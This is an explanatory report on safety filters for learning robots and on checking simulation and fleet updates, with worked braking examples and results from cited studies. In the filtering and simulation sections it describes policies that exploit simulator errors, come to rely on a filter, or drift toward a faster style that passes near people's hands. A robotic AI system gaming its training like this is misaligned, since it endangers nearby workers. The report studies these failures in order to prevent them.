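Suppose a robot can brake at 2 m/s² and has 1 metre in which to stop. The filter then allows speeds up to 2 m/s, so a proposal to drive at 1.8 m/s passes unchanged. At 3 m/s the robot would need 2.25 metres to stop, so the filter rejects that proposal and the fallback controller applies the brakes. The filter applies the same check whether the proposal came from a well-trained policy or from random exploration.

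Recovery RL has the same layout, but it learns both its critic and its recovery policy from data, so neither is a trusted component in the Simplex sense.

### Calculating what is safe

The braking formula is simple because the robot drives in a straight line and the person stands still. For harder cases, engineers have several methods, which differ mainly in how much they calculate in advance.

A *shield* is a safety filter computed from a formal rule and a model with discrete states. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Engineers might divide the floor into cells and write the rule "never enter a cell that a person occupies". A program then works backwards from the states that break the rule. Suppose the robot's speed is measured in cells per step and can change by only one between steps. If the robot is moving at speed 2 and is two cells from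 a person, it hits them. From three cells away, it moves to one cell away, slows to speed 1 and still hits them, so the program marks that state as unsafe too. From four cells away, it can stop in time.

While the robot is running, the shield only has to look up which actions are safe. It can limit the policy to safe actions before it chooses, or replace unsafe actions afterward. The drawback is the number of states. With 2,500 cells, three speeds and one person, there are about 19 million states, and a second person raises this to about 47 billion.

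A *control barrier function* avoids the grid by using a formula. For the braking robot, it could be

h = 2a(d − 0.5) − v²

This number is positive while the robot can still stop in time, and zero when it only just can. The filter then enforces a rule about how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −κh

The rule allows h to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, but not to fall at all at the edge. If κ is 2 per second and the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, then 2.5 metres from the person it can keep its speed but not accelerate. At 2 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1.5 metres it must brake fully. At each step, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, so it corrects the policy gradually, whereas a Simplex filter would switch at the last moment. To build this filter, engineers need the robot's equations of motion and a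 suitable h, and there is no general method for finding a good h for a complicated robot.

*Reachability analysis* computes the safe set itself. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the central equation as

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is the robot's current margin, such as its distance from the person minus 0.5 metres, and f(s, a) is the state that follows if it takes action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. For the braking robot, V is d − 0.5 − v²/(2a), where a is the braking deceleration. At 1.5 metres from the person and 3 metres per second, V is −1.25, so the robot will break the limit whatever it does, even though it is still a metre away from the limit. Solving the equation also gives the fallback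 controller, which always takes the action that keeps V highest.

The exact calculation needs a grid over all the numbers that describe the robot's state. With 100 values for each number, a simple car with three numbers needs a million grid points. An arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so it has 14 numbers and would need 10²⁸ points. For such robots, engineers approximate V with a neural network and lose the guarantee.

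A *predictive safety filter* does most of its computation while the robot is moving. At every step it searches for a short plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, stays within every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds one, the robot takes the plan's first action. Otherwise the robot continues with the last plan that worked, which still ends safely. The warehouse robot takes one second to brake from 2 metres per second, so its plans must cover at least one second. The model must stay accurate over the whole plan, and the computer must finish the search before the next action is due.

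A variant that needs less computation simulates only the fallback controller after the proposed action. In a test with a pendulum that had to stay upright, Hamilton and colleagues' filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to five seconds of the fallback. If the pendulum broke its limit at any point in the simulation, the filter used the fallback instead of the proposed action.

### The safety functions robots already have

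Factories used simpler checks of this kind long before robots could learn. The most familiar is the emergency stop. *Knowing Their Limits*, from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, explains that for an industrial robot bolted in place, pressing the red button cuts the power and halts all motion. A gentler version, the category 1 stop, keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. Force limiting caps how hard the motors can push, or stops the arm when it meets too much resistance.

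Some robots also slow down as people approach. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller sets a speed limit using much the same braking formula, with allowances for delays and the person's movement. If the warehouse robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and the person is walking towards it at 1 metre per second, these allowances reduce the safe speed at 1.5 metres from 2 metres per second to about 1.

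Most of these functions respond to a measured speed, force or distance, regardless of what the policy has proposed. They are crude but fairly easy to test, and a new version of the policy doesn't affect them. However, they can't prevent all harm. If a person takes a second to hit the emergency stop, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels two metres in that time. Stopping can also cause harm, because an arm that freezes while pressing someone against a table may keep them pinned there.

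### A correct filter with the wrong model

Suppose someone has just mopped the warehouse floor, and the robot can now brake at only 1.5 m/s². The filter still assumes 2 m/s², so at 1.5 metres from the person it still allows 2 metres per second. Stopping now takes

2² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.33 metres

The robot crosses the half-metre line at 1 metre per second and stops 0.17 metres from the person. The formula is correct and the software has no bugs. A proof that the robot would keep its distance would still be valid for a dry floor.

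The software could detect the error, but too late, because the brakes would already be fully on. After half a metre of hard braking, the robot is still moving at 1.58 metres per second when it should have slowed to 1.41.

Engineers could design the filter for the most slippery floor the robot will ever meet. If they assumed a braking deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the filter would allow 1.73 m/s in the same position, and the robot would drive slightly slower than necessary on dry days. They could also let the robot estimate its grip from recent stops, but if it rarely brakes hard, it will collect little data about how hard it can brake.

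### When the filter doesn't detect the person

Even on a dry floor, a filter can't protect someone its sensors have missed. It lets the robot move at a speed that would be safe in an empty aisle. If the sensors pick up the person half a second late, a robot moving at 2 metres per second has covered another metre. It then has half a metre left and hits the person at about 1.4 metres per second despite full braking.

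Error rates for single images can make a detector look better than it is, because its misses usually aren't independent. Someone crouching behind a pallet looks much the same from one image to the next, so a detector that misses them once may go on missing them for several seconds. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a person in 1% of images would miss them in five consecutive images only once in ten billion times. Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but then the robot will also stop for a coat on a hook, and workers may look for ways to switch the filter off.

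The most capable detectors are neural networks. A filter that uses one is partly learned, so the argument for trusting it has to rest on measurement instead of proof. If the maker also retrains the detector on data from the fleet, the filter changes over time just as the policy does.

### What filtering does to learning

A filter also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the warehouse arm's policy outputs a grip force of 80 newtons, the filter reduces it to 45, and the box reaches the shelf intact. The learning algorithm then has to attribute that success to one of the two actions.

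When a policy proposes gripping with 80 newtons and the filter reduces the force to 45, the learning algorithm has to credit the result to one of the two forces. If it credits 80 newtons, the policy learns that 80 newtons works, which is true only while the filter is there. If it credits the 45 newtons the arm used, the policy learns something true about gripping but gets no information about 80 newtons and may keep proposing it. A compromise is to credit the proposed action and subtract a penalty whenever the filter changes it.

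Hamilton and colleagues compared these options in simulation. They trained 880 policies, ten for each combination of task, filter, learning algorithm and way of assigning credit, and tested each policy with and without the filter. The figures below are for a two-dimensional task in which a spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The filter was a Simplex filter with a pre-calculated safe set.

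| How the policy trained | Success with filter | Success without filter | Steps that broke a limit without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 0.2% |
| Filter, proposed action credited | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Filter, proposed action credited, penalty | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Filter, executed action credited | 0% | 0% | 100% |

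In the third row, removing the filter hardly affected success, but the policy broke a speed limit on two-thirds of its steps. It had learned to dock but relied on the filter to keep it within the speed limit, so its success rate doesn't show that it could manage without the filter.

Policies trained by crediting the executed action did worst. They never docked, and the filter overrode them on almost every step. In the pendulum task, these policies stayed upright for all 200 steps with the filter, but only 65 steps on average without it. This is consistent with the results for Recovery RL, which credits the proposed action.

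A penalty doesn't always prevent dependence on the filter. Another filter simulated its fallback instead of using a pre-calculated safe set. Removing it cut success at the same docking task from 92% to 34% for policies trained without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% for policies trained with one. Within each group of ten policies, some became dependent and others didn't, although they differed only in the random numbers used in training.

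Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a filter, but with a penalty for violations, most consistently produced good policies. A robot near people can't train that way, because it would have to commit the violations. Among the options with a filter, they recommend the penalty. All these filters used an exact model of a simulated world, so the experiments don't test what happens when the model is wrong. The comparison of learning algorithms is even weaker evidence, because one of the two almost never learned to dock. The figures above come from the other algorithm.

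Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning using the original code. They found that some comparisons gave the safe learner easier starting positions, or tuned its settings but not the other learner's. Once they corrected for this, nearly all the claimed improvements disappeared. This is a reason to be cautious about any single paper that reports a large gain from filtering.

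*Learning When to Act* (2026) covers tasks in which the policy decides both what to do and how long to wait before its next command. It reports that switching off the filter and its penalty made a simulated drone stray about three times as far from its target state. The drone also needed commands more often, every 0.22 seconds on average instead of every 0.28. Results for a pole on a cart were similar. Because the experiment removed both the filter and the penalty, it can't show which helped more.

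A policy's dependence on its filter could cause trouble even though nobody would deliberately remove the filter from a warehouse robot. A maker might copy the policy to a robot model with a different filter, or the filter might lose a sensor. Dependence probably also makes errors in the filter's model more dangerous. If a policy is rewarded for speed and not penalized for interventions, training would tend to push it to approach people at exactly the fastest speed the filter allows. On the wet floor, it would then rely on the filter's wrong braking figure at every approach, whereas a cautious policy rarely would.

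### Robots that fall when they stop

Simplex designs depend on a safe fallback, which for most machines is stopping. But a legged robot needs power to balance, so an emergency stop that cuts power makes it collapse, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told an industry session that humanoids lacked even a basic emergency stop.

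Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of its humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard. They moved the controller on board, where it could step in if the main control system "made a bad decision", and added a category 1 stop. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the onboard controller meets performance level d, a reliability grade in machine safety standards. Agility still considered this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept all its deployed robots behind barriers.

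Digit 5 is meant to work without them. Agility Robotics launched the robot on 15 September 2026, announcing it in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). It watches for people and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This is a sensible fallback, although it looked like cowering to some viewers. A kneeling robot is presumably steadier than a standing one and has less far to fall if something else goes wrong.

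Kneeling takes time, however. If it took a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres, and someone who comes round a corner may already be closer than that. The robot may also be holding a heavy box overhead, and dropping to its knees with it could be more dangerous than standing still. Digit 5 can lift about 23 kilograms and reach shelves 2.2 metres high, according to *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). Agility's technology chief has said that the robot chooses among several responses depending on the kind of human presence it detects.

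Digit 5 detects people with AI software running on an Nvidia computer inside the robot, so its safety depends partly on a learned component. Agility argues that makers should measure how often such models fail and keep checking them after deployment. The company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but Claims Journal notes that the earlier versions had to work behind barriers. Those hours are good evidence that the robots can do warehouse work, but weak evidence of how often Digit 5 will miss a person standing beside it.

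Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Siemens studied when a humanoid robot can stop safely. Their fallback was a neutral standing pose with the arms hanging down, which let people attach a harness and then switch off the power. Getting into this pose can be risky if the floor is slippery, the robot is holding something or people are close by. The team searched in simulation for rare states from which the robot couldn't reach the pose safely, and used them to build PRISM, a monitor that warns a human operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. Siemens demonstrated it on a commercial humanoid a little over four feet tall.

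PRISM in effect estimates the safe set of the fallback controller. Such a monitor may need new simulations from time to time if the robot keeps learning, because an updated policy can put the robot in positions the old one never reached, such as leaning far over a conveyor belt.

### Spills and other hazards without a formula

*Latent safety filters* extend reachability analysis to hazards that nobody can usefully describe with an equation. Engineers can write down the distance to a person, but not when an open bag of sweets will spill, which depends on the bag's stiffness, the position of its contents and how the gripper pulls. The filters use people's ability to recognise a spill in a photograph.

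Nakamura and colleagues begin with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. A second network, trained on images that people have labelled, classifies whether a latent state shows a failure. The method then solves the reachability equation approximately, using the world model's predictions in place of equations of motion. This gives an estimate of V for each latent state and a fallback policy that steers away from failures.

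The filter gives earlier warning than a classifier that only recognises failures. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded sequence, the filter identified failure as unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip, while the failure classifier reacted at step 28, when they had fallen.

In 50 trials of that task, a block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it. The arm completed the task safely in the other 80% of filtered trials. A safety critic of the kind used in Recovery RL was harder to tune. With one threshold, blocks fell in 28% of trials. With a stricter one, they fell in 22%, but the arm failed to finish the task in 70%.

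The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag properly and 150 in which they spilled it. The researchers then deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a bag they had secretly sealed inside, so that lifting it by the wrong end seemed harmless. On its own, this policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in four trials (26.4%), and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

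The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which lost one sweet in 15 trials with or without it. The same filter worked when a person controlled the arm, blocking a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag but only slowing a gentle sideways swing. The filter therefore doesn't depend on a particular policy, which is what a robot with a changing policy needs.

New bag colours and a black tablecloth caused no problems. But when the researchers switched to M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery, the filter failed to prevent spills with both the classic and the peanut bags. With the classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image-processing part treated the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the predictive part still predicted that they would move like the old ones. This failure is much like the one on the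 wet floor, except that here the error isn't in a number someone can look up and correct.

The method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the failure classifier and the estimate of V can each be wrong. Like a safety critic, it also needs examples of failure, so it is better suited to protecting goods than people.

Later work tries to fix some of these weaknesses. The filter relies on futures predicted by the world model, both in training and when it checks the robot's actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) takes the model's uncertainty into account, so that the robot can also avoid situations the model can't predict reliably. *AnySafe* (2025) lets people change the limit while the robot is in use by supplying an image of what it should avoid, whereas the original filter would have to be recomputed for each new limit.

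Compressing the images creates a more basic problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish between two situations only if their latent states differ. If a full cup and an empty cup produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so it will either slow the robot down for empty cups or let it spill full ones. A proof about the latent state doesn't automatically apply to the real cup.

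## How far can simulation replace risky trials?

Simulation can replace most of the clumsy early trials of a new policy, and it usually shows which of two policies will do a task better. It is less reliable at predicting how often a real robot will exceed its safety limits. A policy that stays within those limits in simulation can far exceed them on real hardware.

### Why robots make their mistakes in software first

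A simulated crash damages nothing, and simulated robots practise very quickly. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) could run 200 million simulated training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. A real robot taking 30 steps a second would need 77 days without a break to do the same number.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits simulation with helping to produce four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that beat human champions at racing. It also warns that a policy can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors, which can make it dangerous on real hardware. For example, if simulated fingers can sink slightly into a box, the policy may learn a grip that no real hand could reproduce.

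Liu's air-hockey arm hit the puck about as fast on the real table (0.97 metres per second) as in simulation (0.92), but its aim didn't carry over, and it rarely scored at first.

### Where the gap comes from

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in the real world. For robots that handle objects, contact is a major cause. Real surfaces deform, and their friction changes with speed. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction rule, and they check for collisions only at fixed intervals. If a finger moves at one metre per second and the simulator checks every two milliseconds, the finger can be two millimetres inside a box before the simulator detects contact.

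Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once, but real motors lag, have some play in their gears, and weaken as the battery drains. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, an arm moving at one metre per second travels five centimetres before it responds to a new command.

Simulated sensors also give cleaner data than real ones. The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) mentions depth cameras that return no reading from shiny or transparent surfaces. Many simulators add random noise that is independent from one reading to the next, whereas real errors tend to persist.

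Soft objects are hard to simulate because most simulators model objects as rigid. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a project on learning from robots' failures, found the mismatch between real and simulated objects particularly significant for objects that deform. People are even harder to simulate. Simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, so a policy may learn to rely on them stepping aside.

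Engineers often add protective virtual walls to the real robot but leave them out of the simulation, so the policy first encounters them on hardware.

A single wrong value in a simulator, such as an object's weight, can make its results misleading. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested several policies on the same tasks in simulation and on a real arm. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

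### How small errors add up

Suppose that, whatever the robot does, the probability of any outcome at the next step differs by at most ε between the simulator and the world. Let p_sim and p_real be the chances of at least one violation over H steps. Then

|p_real − p_sim| ≤ Hε

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh (2002). It holds because we can pair a simulated run with a real run that starts in the same state and matches it as closely as the probabilities allow. The two runs separate with probability at most ε at each step, so they separate at some point with probability at most Hε. If they never separate, either both contain a violation or neither does.

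At 30 steps a second, one minute is 1,800 steps. With ε at 0.0001, the bound is 1,800 × 0.0001 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points, so a policy that breaks a limit in 1% of simulated minutes could break it in up to 19% of real ones. Keeping the bound below one in a million would require an ε below about 6 in 10 billion.

The bound is slightly loose because it counts runs that have already separated as if they could separate again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two sets of possible states still overlap. Their reasoning gives

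1 − (1 − ε)^H

or 16.5 points in this example. Over an eight-hour shift, even this version comes to almost 100 points, so it rules out nothing.

The larger source of pessimism is the assumption that whenever the simulated and real runs diverge, exactly one of them ends in a violation. Usually a divergence doesn't lead to that. If a box lands a centimetre to the left of where the simulator put it, the offset shows up in the next image and the policy corrects for it.

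But Lobel and Parr show that the worst case is possible. In their example, the robot stays in a good state forever in one world, while in the other it has a small chance at every step of falling into a bad state it can't leave. A simulator without people can differ from reality in nearly the same way. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step that someone walks in front of the robot too late for it to stop. The real chance of a violation within a minute is 16.5%, while the simulated chance is zero.

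ε is hard to measure because it has to hold in every state, including ones the robot has never visited. Even in a single state, the robot would have to repeat an action about 30,000 times without producing an outcome missing from the simulator before engineers could be 95% confident that such an outcome has a probability below 0.0001. Engineers can't return a robot to exactly the same state that many times.

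Data from a robot's everyday work are only partly useful. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma, for errors measured on recorded data, which adds a term for the difference between the policy being tested and the policy that collected the data. A robot that keeps learning changes its policy with every update, so measurements made under an old policy become less informative.

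The definition of ε also ignores how far apart the simulated and real outcomes are. If a simulated finger always stops at 10.00 millimetres and the real one at 10.01, the outcomes never match, so ε is 1, its highest possible value, even though the error is harmless.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is *system identification*, which means measuring the real robot's masses, friction and delays and entering them in the simulator. This takes time on the robot, and engineers have to repeat it as parts wear. It also can't add physics that the simulator doesn't model, so if a simulated box is rigid, adjusting its friction won't make it crumple.

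*Domain randomisation* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different friction, lighting or motor strength, in the hope that one of them resembles the real world. This avoids much of the work of measuring the real conditions, but the policy usually learns to do well on average across the versions. Suppose it breaks its limit in every episode on one simulated floor out of 20 and never on the rest. Its average violation rate is 5%, but the rate would be 100% in a warehouse with that floor.

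Engineers can also *learn a correction* by recording where the real robot's motion departs from the simulation and training a neural network to supply the difference. *ASAP* (2025) did this for athletic movements on humanoids, but its correction still depended on risky trials. The work damaged two Unitree G1 robots and required a motion-capture system. In a simulated test, a correction for all 23 joints took more than 400 episodes. The researchers considered that impractical on hardware, so they used a smaller model covering four ankle joints.

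The last option is to *rebuild the site* from photographs and scans. This reproduces shapes and appearances well, but a photograph doesn't show how heavy or slippery something is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, generated 3D models of about 120 objects from single photographs, scanned the background and matched the cameras. They also tuned the lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation, but the correlation between simulated and real scores was only 0.72 for one policy and 0.59 for another. When they left out the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions, its correlation fell to −0.05.

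Robots can also move more slowly. This lowers output, but it makes errors in the model matter less and reduces the force of any collision.

### Charging the policy for doubt

SPiDR changes domain randomisation so that it takes account of safety. At every simulated step, several copies of the simulator with different physical settings predict what will happen next. The method measures how much their predictions disagree and adds this to the cost of the action:

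new cost = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

Here c is the ordinary cost of a violation, v is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over the numbers that describe the state, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. When a car turns gently, all the copies predict nearly the same path. When it turns hard at full speed, their predictions scatter, which raises the cost of the action. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the simulator is unreliable.

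A proof by As and colleagues shows that if the added penalty is large enough to cover the true gap between simulation and reality, the robot's expected cost stays within its budget from the first real trial. Their measure of the gap takes distance into account, so an error of a hundredth of a millimetre adds little to it. But the proof assumes that the real robot behaves much like the simulated ones, and the right penalty weight, λ, depends on quantities that are unknown beforehand. In practice, they started with a large λ and lowered it over successive real trials until the measured cost came close to the budget.

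SPiDR's tests used a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. For the Go1, a violation meant moving a joint into the outer quarter of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within their safety limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both real robots. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limits on both robots. The car also did its task better with SPiDR, because the ordinary policy drove too fast and overshot the target.

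Simpler fixes didn't work as well. Training the car with a budget of zero reduced its real violations, but not to the permitted level. In a separate simulated test, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 also left the car over its limit.

These are good results for policies with no real-world practice, and one could serve as the cautious starting point that SOOPER needs. However, the guarantee covers only the average cost. It also relies on differences between copies of the same simulator, which may all leave out the same thing. If none of them includes a person, comparing them won't reveal that someone could be in the aisle.

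### Success can carry over without safety

A robot can keep its success rate in the real world and still lose its safety margin. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a policy may still place objects accurately while exceeding force limits or leaving less room to recover. If an arm has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a shelf is one centimetre closer than in the simulation, the arm will press 10 newtons harder than planned, but the box will still end up on the shelf. On the real Go1, performance fell by about as much with ordinary domain randomisation as with SPiDR, but only SPiDR's policies stayed within the joint limits.

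In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured success and safety separately. They built 200 simulated household tasks and wrote formal rules against events such as spills and collisions, which a program checked at every step. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule. They then applied the same rules to a real Franka arm. They report that the results partly agreed with the simulation, and they consider the simulation a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

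Some of the disagreement may come from real scenes that only approximately matched the simulated ones, but inactivity may account for more. In simulation, policies without extra training on these tasks looked 78–83% safe, though often because they never touched anything. When they engaged with an object, they broke a rule in 30–54% of runs. If a policy stays still in simulation but reaches the object in reality, or vice versa, its violation rates in the two settings would be very different.

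Simulators can also consistently overestimate how often a policy succeeds. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 67 paired episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm.

Badithela and colleagues correct this kind of bias with a small number of paired trials:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

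If a policy scores 90% in a large simulated test, and its real score in the paired trials is 18 points below its simulated score, its estimated real score is 72%. In the experiments, this method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for an equally precise answer by 20–25%. In the case with a correlation of −0.05, it didn't reduce the number at all. Similarly, if simulated safety violations don't predict real ones, simulation won't reduce the number of real safety tests needed.

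### Testing policies inside a video model

A neural network that predicts video can replace a hand-built simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's video generator Veo adapted to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. The robot's control policy uses the generated images to choose its next movement, as it would use images from real cameras.

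The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The video model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates, the opposite of the bias in *SO-101 Bench*. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance more than a new background or extra clutter.

The simulator's most useful feature for safety is that people can edit hazards into the first image. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls real tests of dangerous situations "unsafe by definition". In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

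This shows that a video model can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. But the published examples don't show how many hazards it misses, so finding none would be weak evidence of safety. The model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and sometimes an object appears from nowhere. Each episode lasts only eight seconds, and *RoboWorld* (2026), a project on faster simulators of this kind, warns that errors can build up over longer runs and bias the scores. A video also doesn't directly show how hard a gripper is pressing.

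### What still has to come from the world

A simulator lacks some facts until somebody measures them on site, such as how slippery the floor is this morning or how stiff an unfamiliar bag is. The air-hockey arm had to learn its aim on the real table, but its controller allowed only movements within limits written in advance. These limits kept the mallet on the table, the elbow and wrist clear of it, and every joint within its range.

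Field data can shrink the gap between simulation and reality without any exploration. A working fleet already records its commands and their results, so engineers can replay the commands in the simulator and measure how far the simulated motion differs from the recorded motion. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this check when real trials are too costly or dangerous. If a robot's real stops are longer than its simulated ones week after week, its brakes or the floor have probably changed.

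Such records are limited because they mostly cover routine operation. Zhang, Dai and colleagues note that detailed contact data from failures and near misses are scarce. For instance, a robot that rarely brakes hard records few emergency stops.

Robots can collect some of this missing data without endangering anyone, because nobody has to be within reach. They could brake hard in an empty aisle at night, or press on a force sensor instead of a person's hand. Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which a robot chooses real actions to identify the physical quantities that matter most for its task. This is still exploration, and it may wear out parts.

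Human behaviour is harder to learn from recordings, because they show how workers act around a robot running its current policy, and workers may act differently when the policy changes. For example, if a robot learns to move more smoothly, people may start to stand closer to it.

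## How can a new version be checked before it reaches a fleet?

A maker can check a new version by freezing it, comparing it with the old one on the same tasks, and installing it on a few robots before the rest. These checks catch versions that are clearly worse. They can't show that a new version almost never hurts anyone, because that would take more time than a maker is likely to have. So part of the safety argument has to rest on components that don't change between versions.

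### One policy, many robots

Sharing a policy lets a whole fleet learn from one robot's rare failure. If each robot has a certain kind of jam about once a year, a robot learning alone waits about a year for its first example, while a fleet of 96 sees one about every four days.

Robots that share a policy also share its faults. Suppose any newly trained policy has a 1% chance of mishandling glass bottles. If 96 robots each trained their own policy, about one of them would have this fault, and the others could take over its work. If all 96 use the same policy, there is a 1% chance that they all have the fault. The average number of faulty robots is the same, but every robot could start dropping bottles at once when a new product arrives. A bad version can also spread quickly. In *Learning while Deploying*, 99% of policy updates reached a robot within 55 seconds.

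### How an update can go wrong

Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, because training on a new task changes numbers that the old skills depended on. Researchers disagree about how badly this affects vision-language-action models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports little forgetting, and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) calls such models "natural continual learners" when they train by reinforcement learning. But *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when a model simply imitated demonstrations of one real-world task after another, and argues that earlier evaluations made the models look too robust. With a better training recipe, its model learned a series of ten tasks. Part of the disagreement may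 come from differences in how the models were trained.

The fleet systems differ in how much they protect old skills. *Learning while Deploying* draws about half of each training batch from its original recordings and, while the fleet is learning, freezes the part of the policy that interprets images and language. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains only on a moving window of recent successes, without the original demonstrations. A skill that the fleet hasn't used for a while could drop out of that window. The experiment didn't test this, because each policy did a single task.

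A policy that learns from its own behaviour shapes its future training data. Suppose an arm has a careful style that succeeds 94% of the time and a fast style that passes close to people's hands and succeeds 98% of the time. It starts by using each style half the time, and after every round it imitates only its successes. The ratio of fast to careful attempts grows by a factor of 98/94 per round, so the arm uses the fast style in about 70% of attempts after 20 rounds and 89% after 50. Each update changes the behaviour only slightly, and the success rate rises throughout. Engineers who compare each version only with the previous one would probably miss the change, so they should also compare it with the version they first approved.

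Wrong labels do more damage as a policy improves. Suppose operators mislabel 1% of successes and 1% of failures. When the policy succeeds 80% of the time, about 4% of the episodes marked as failures are really successes. When it succeeds 98% of the time, a third of them are. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, failures determine which movements the policy practises most, so a third of that guidance would come from successful episodes.

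Software faults can corrupt episodes too. After a crash, out-of-date actions could enter the training data paired with unrelated images. *Learning from Fleet Experience* warns that no error would appear and training "would silently learn from inconsistent pairs". Its system tags each message with the identity of the program that sent it, which lets it catch and discard these actions. A tag wouldn't reveal a smeared camera lens, though, because the images would still come from the right robot.

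Robots in both fleets can run different versions at the same moment because they finish their episodes at different times. An engineer who pools their records may count an old version's incident-free hours as evidence for a new one. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a log that would prevent this by storing the software version, sensor inputs and operating conditions for every decision. They acknowledge that keeping such a log isn't always feasible.

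### What a clean record proves

As with the incident records, n hours without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 3/n per hour. Even if there were no violations in the roughly 60 robot-hours from *Learning while Deploying*, they would show only that the rate is below 0.05 per hour, or one violation every 20 hours. Those hours were also spread over many versions, so the evidence for any one version is even weaker.

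Success rates have the same problem. The best result in *Learning from Fleet Experience* was 119 successes in 120 trials of arranging flowers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at most one failure is

(1 − p)¹²⁰ + 120p(1 − p)¹¹⁹

The new policy failed once in 120 trials, and the starting policy failed twice. A policy that fails about 3.9% of the time has a 5% chance of doing as well as the new one did, so the new policy could still fail about once in every 25 attempts. The paper lists the change as a 50% reduction in failures, which is correct arithmetic but a difference of one trial. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real improvement of that size, the researchers would have needed about 2,200 trials of each policy.

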